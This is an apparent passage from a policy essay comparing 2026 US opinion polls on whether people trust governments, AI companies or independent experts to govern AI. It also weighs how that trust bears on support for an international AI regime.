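A government can be competent without being well-meaning, and vice versa. In the inequality, an inspectorate that can't find hidden data centres has a low *r*, while officials who would use inspections to punish critics raise *a*. Better pay and training would reduce incompetence but might make malicious officials more effective. Courts, publicity and divided powers are better remedies for bad motives.

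People seem to distinguish how capable a country is in AI from how much they trust it. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. But China was not the country people trusted most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

Many Americans distrust the labs' motives even when the labs ask for regulation. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) found that only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought companies designed them mainly to benefit themselves. Someone in the second group might agree with every clause of a lab's proposed treaty and still oppose it because a lab proposed it.

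Survey questions often mix competence with motives. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), asked whether the US government could regulate AI "effectively" but whether American companies would develop and use it "responsibly". More people lacked confidence in the government than in companies. However, the government question is mainly about competence and the company question is at least partly about motives, so the figures don't show that Americans consider the government less trustworthy.

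### Whom Americans trust to manage AI

American surveys disagree about whether the public trusts government or companies more. In one of the largest, YouGov questioned nearly 52,000 people for Anthropic (2026), and AI companies came last. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but this result is unfavorable to the company. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, however, the technology industry was the most popular choice to oversee AI.

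| Survey | People asked | Question | Government | Companies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Federal 20%; state and local 19% | 15% | Independent experts 43%; international bodies 20% |
| Fox News | US voters, late 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | State governments 26%; Congress 24%; president 11% | 28% | About 10% wanted no regulation |
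| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How confident are you in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly? | 67% had little or no confidence | 59% had little or no confidence | Not asked |
| Fathom | Americans, spring 2026 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Federal agencies 51%; elected officials 37% | 61% | Independent experts 71% |
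| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should have final authority in disputes over AI safety? | 49% | 15% | Not reported |

*The questions are paraphrases.*

Much of the disagreement among these polls comes from their wording. Fox News listed three parts of government separately, and together they drew 61% of voters, more than twice the technology industry's share. Verasight asked about disputes over safety, which people may want settled by someone who doesn't sell the product. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly, and AI companies did better than the federal government, though more people distrusted than trusted each of them.

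Independent experts came first in both surveys that offered them as a choice. This is encouraging for people who want a technical inspectorate, but experts are easy to prefer in the abstract, before anyone has to decide who appoints them, who pays them and what happens when a lab ignores them. Fathom's result also supports a policy it already recommends, giving outside experts a bigger role.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) came closest to asking about an international arrangement. They surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025, and asked respondents who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between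 government and business.

The wording matters here too, because a body that operates AI systems is more like MacAskill's international project than an inspectorate, and people could favour one and oppose the other. The many people who chose "none of the above" may well have had no firm view, since few people have had any reason to think about who should run a superintelligent system.

Opinions of governments and private developers as custodians have also changed over time. A report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI.

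### Whether trust causes the verdict

None of these surveys shows that trust in states or firms causes people to support or oppose an international regime. Sargent and colleagues tested for associations, adjusting for age, sex and income. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but this concern had no clear association with choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

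These results fit the idea that fear of a rival makes people want domestic control, while fear of the technology makes them want international cooperation. But disliking international institutions might make people worry more about China, and a third factor, such as party loyalty, could affect both answers.

General optimism is another possible explanation, since some people may support both the institution and the treaty because they are trusting in general. Li found that people who supported international cooperation and thought AI was good for society tended to trust many institutions more, including the rival government. Pew similarly found that people who were more excited than concerned about AI generally had more trust in every regulator it asked about.

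Many Americans want regulation from a government they don't trust. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. In Verasight's survey, 81% wanted the government to be able to block a risky system, but only 30% trusted it more than Anthropic to judge a model's safety. People may think a flawed regulator is better than none, so low trust in government doesn't necessarily mean opposition to a treaty.

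Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly showing some people evidence of a lab's failures and others evidence of a government's, then asking everyone about the same treaty. Verasight ran a simpler experiment on Senator Sanders's plan to put half of AI companies' shares in a public fund. Support was 69% when the question didn't mention Sanders and 64% when it did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, which suggests that people may judge a policy partly by who proposes it.

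### Whether the events of 2026 changed minds

The clearest recent change in public opinion is in a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in June 2026. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. Because the polls were seven years apart, the change may have had little to do with the events of 2026.

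Verasight ran its survey just after the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline. Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether the dispute changed their views. The interviews also ended on 29 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

None of the people in the trust table appears to have publicly changed sides because of the year's events. Amodei changed his stated view on slowing AI down, citing the Hugging Face attack as one reason. But that change had more to do with the danger of the technology than with whether governments can be trusted, and he still wants several governments to share control. MacAskill became less confident in an international project, but he said so in January, before most of these events, and for other reasons.

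OpenAI's public position has also changed. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but called for common safety thresholds in November 2026. The company may have changed its mind, or it may be saying what any company would say after pausing while its rivals carried on.

Chesterman observes that by mid-2026, concern about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model was beginning to change governments' attitudes to limits on uncontrollable AI. But the American executive order that June concerned voluntary domestic testing, which is far from accepting the global governance that Kratsios had rejected. Chesterman also argues that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. None of the incidents in 2026 did damage close to that scale.

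People may have learned from the events of 2026 without changing their verdict, because those events gave them reasons to fear both labs and governments. Suppose the Hugging Face attack raised the sceptic's *q* from 3% to 6%, while the government's treatment of Anthropic raised *a* from 4% to 5%. The broad regime would now remove three points of risk and add five, so the sceptic would still oppose it. How far *a* should rise is disputed, since the two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for its speech.
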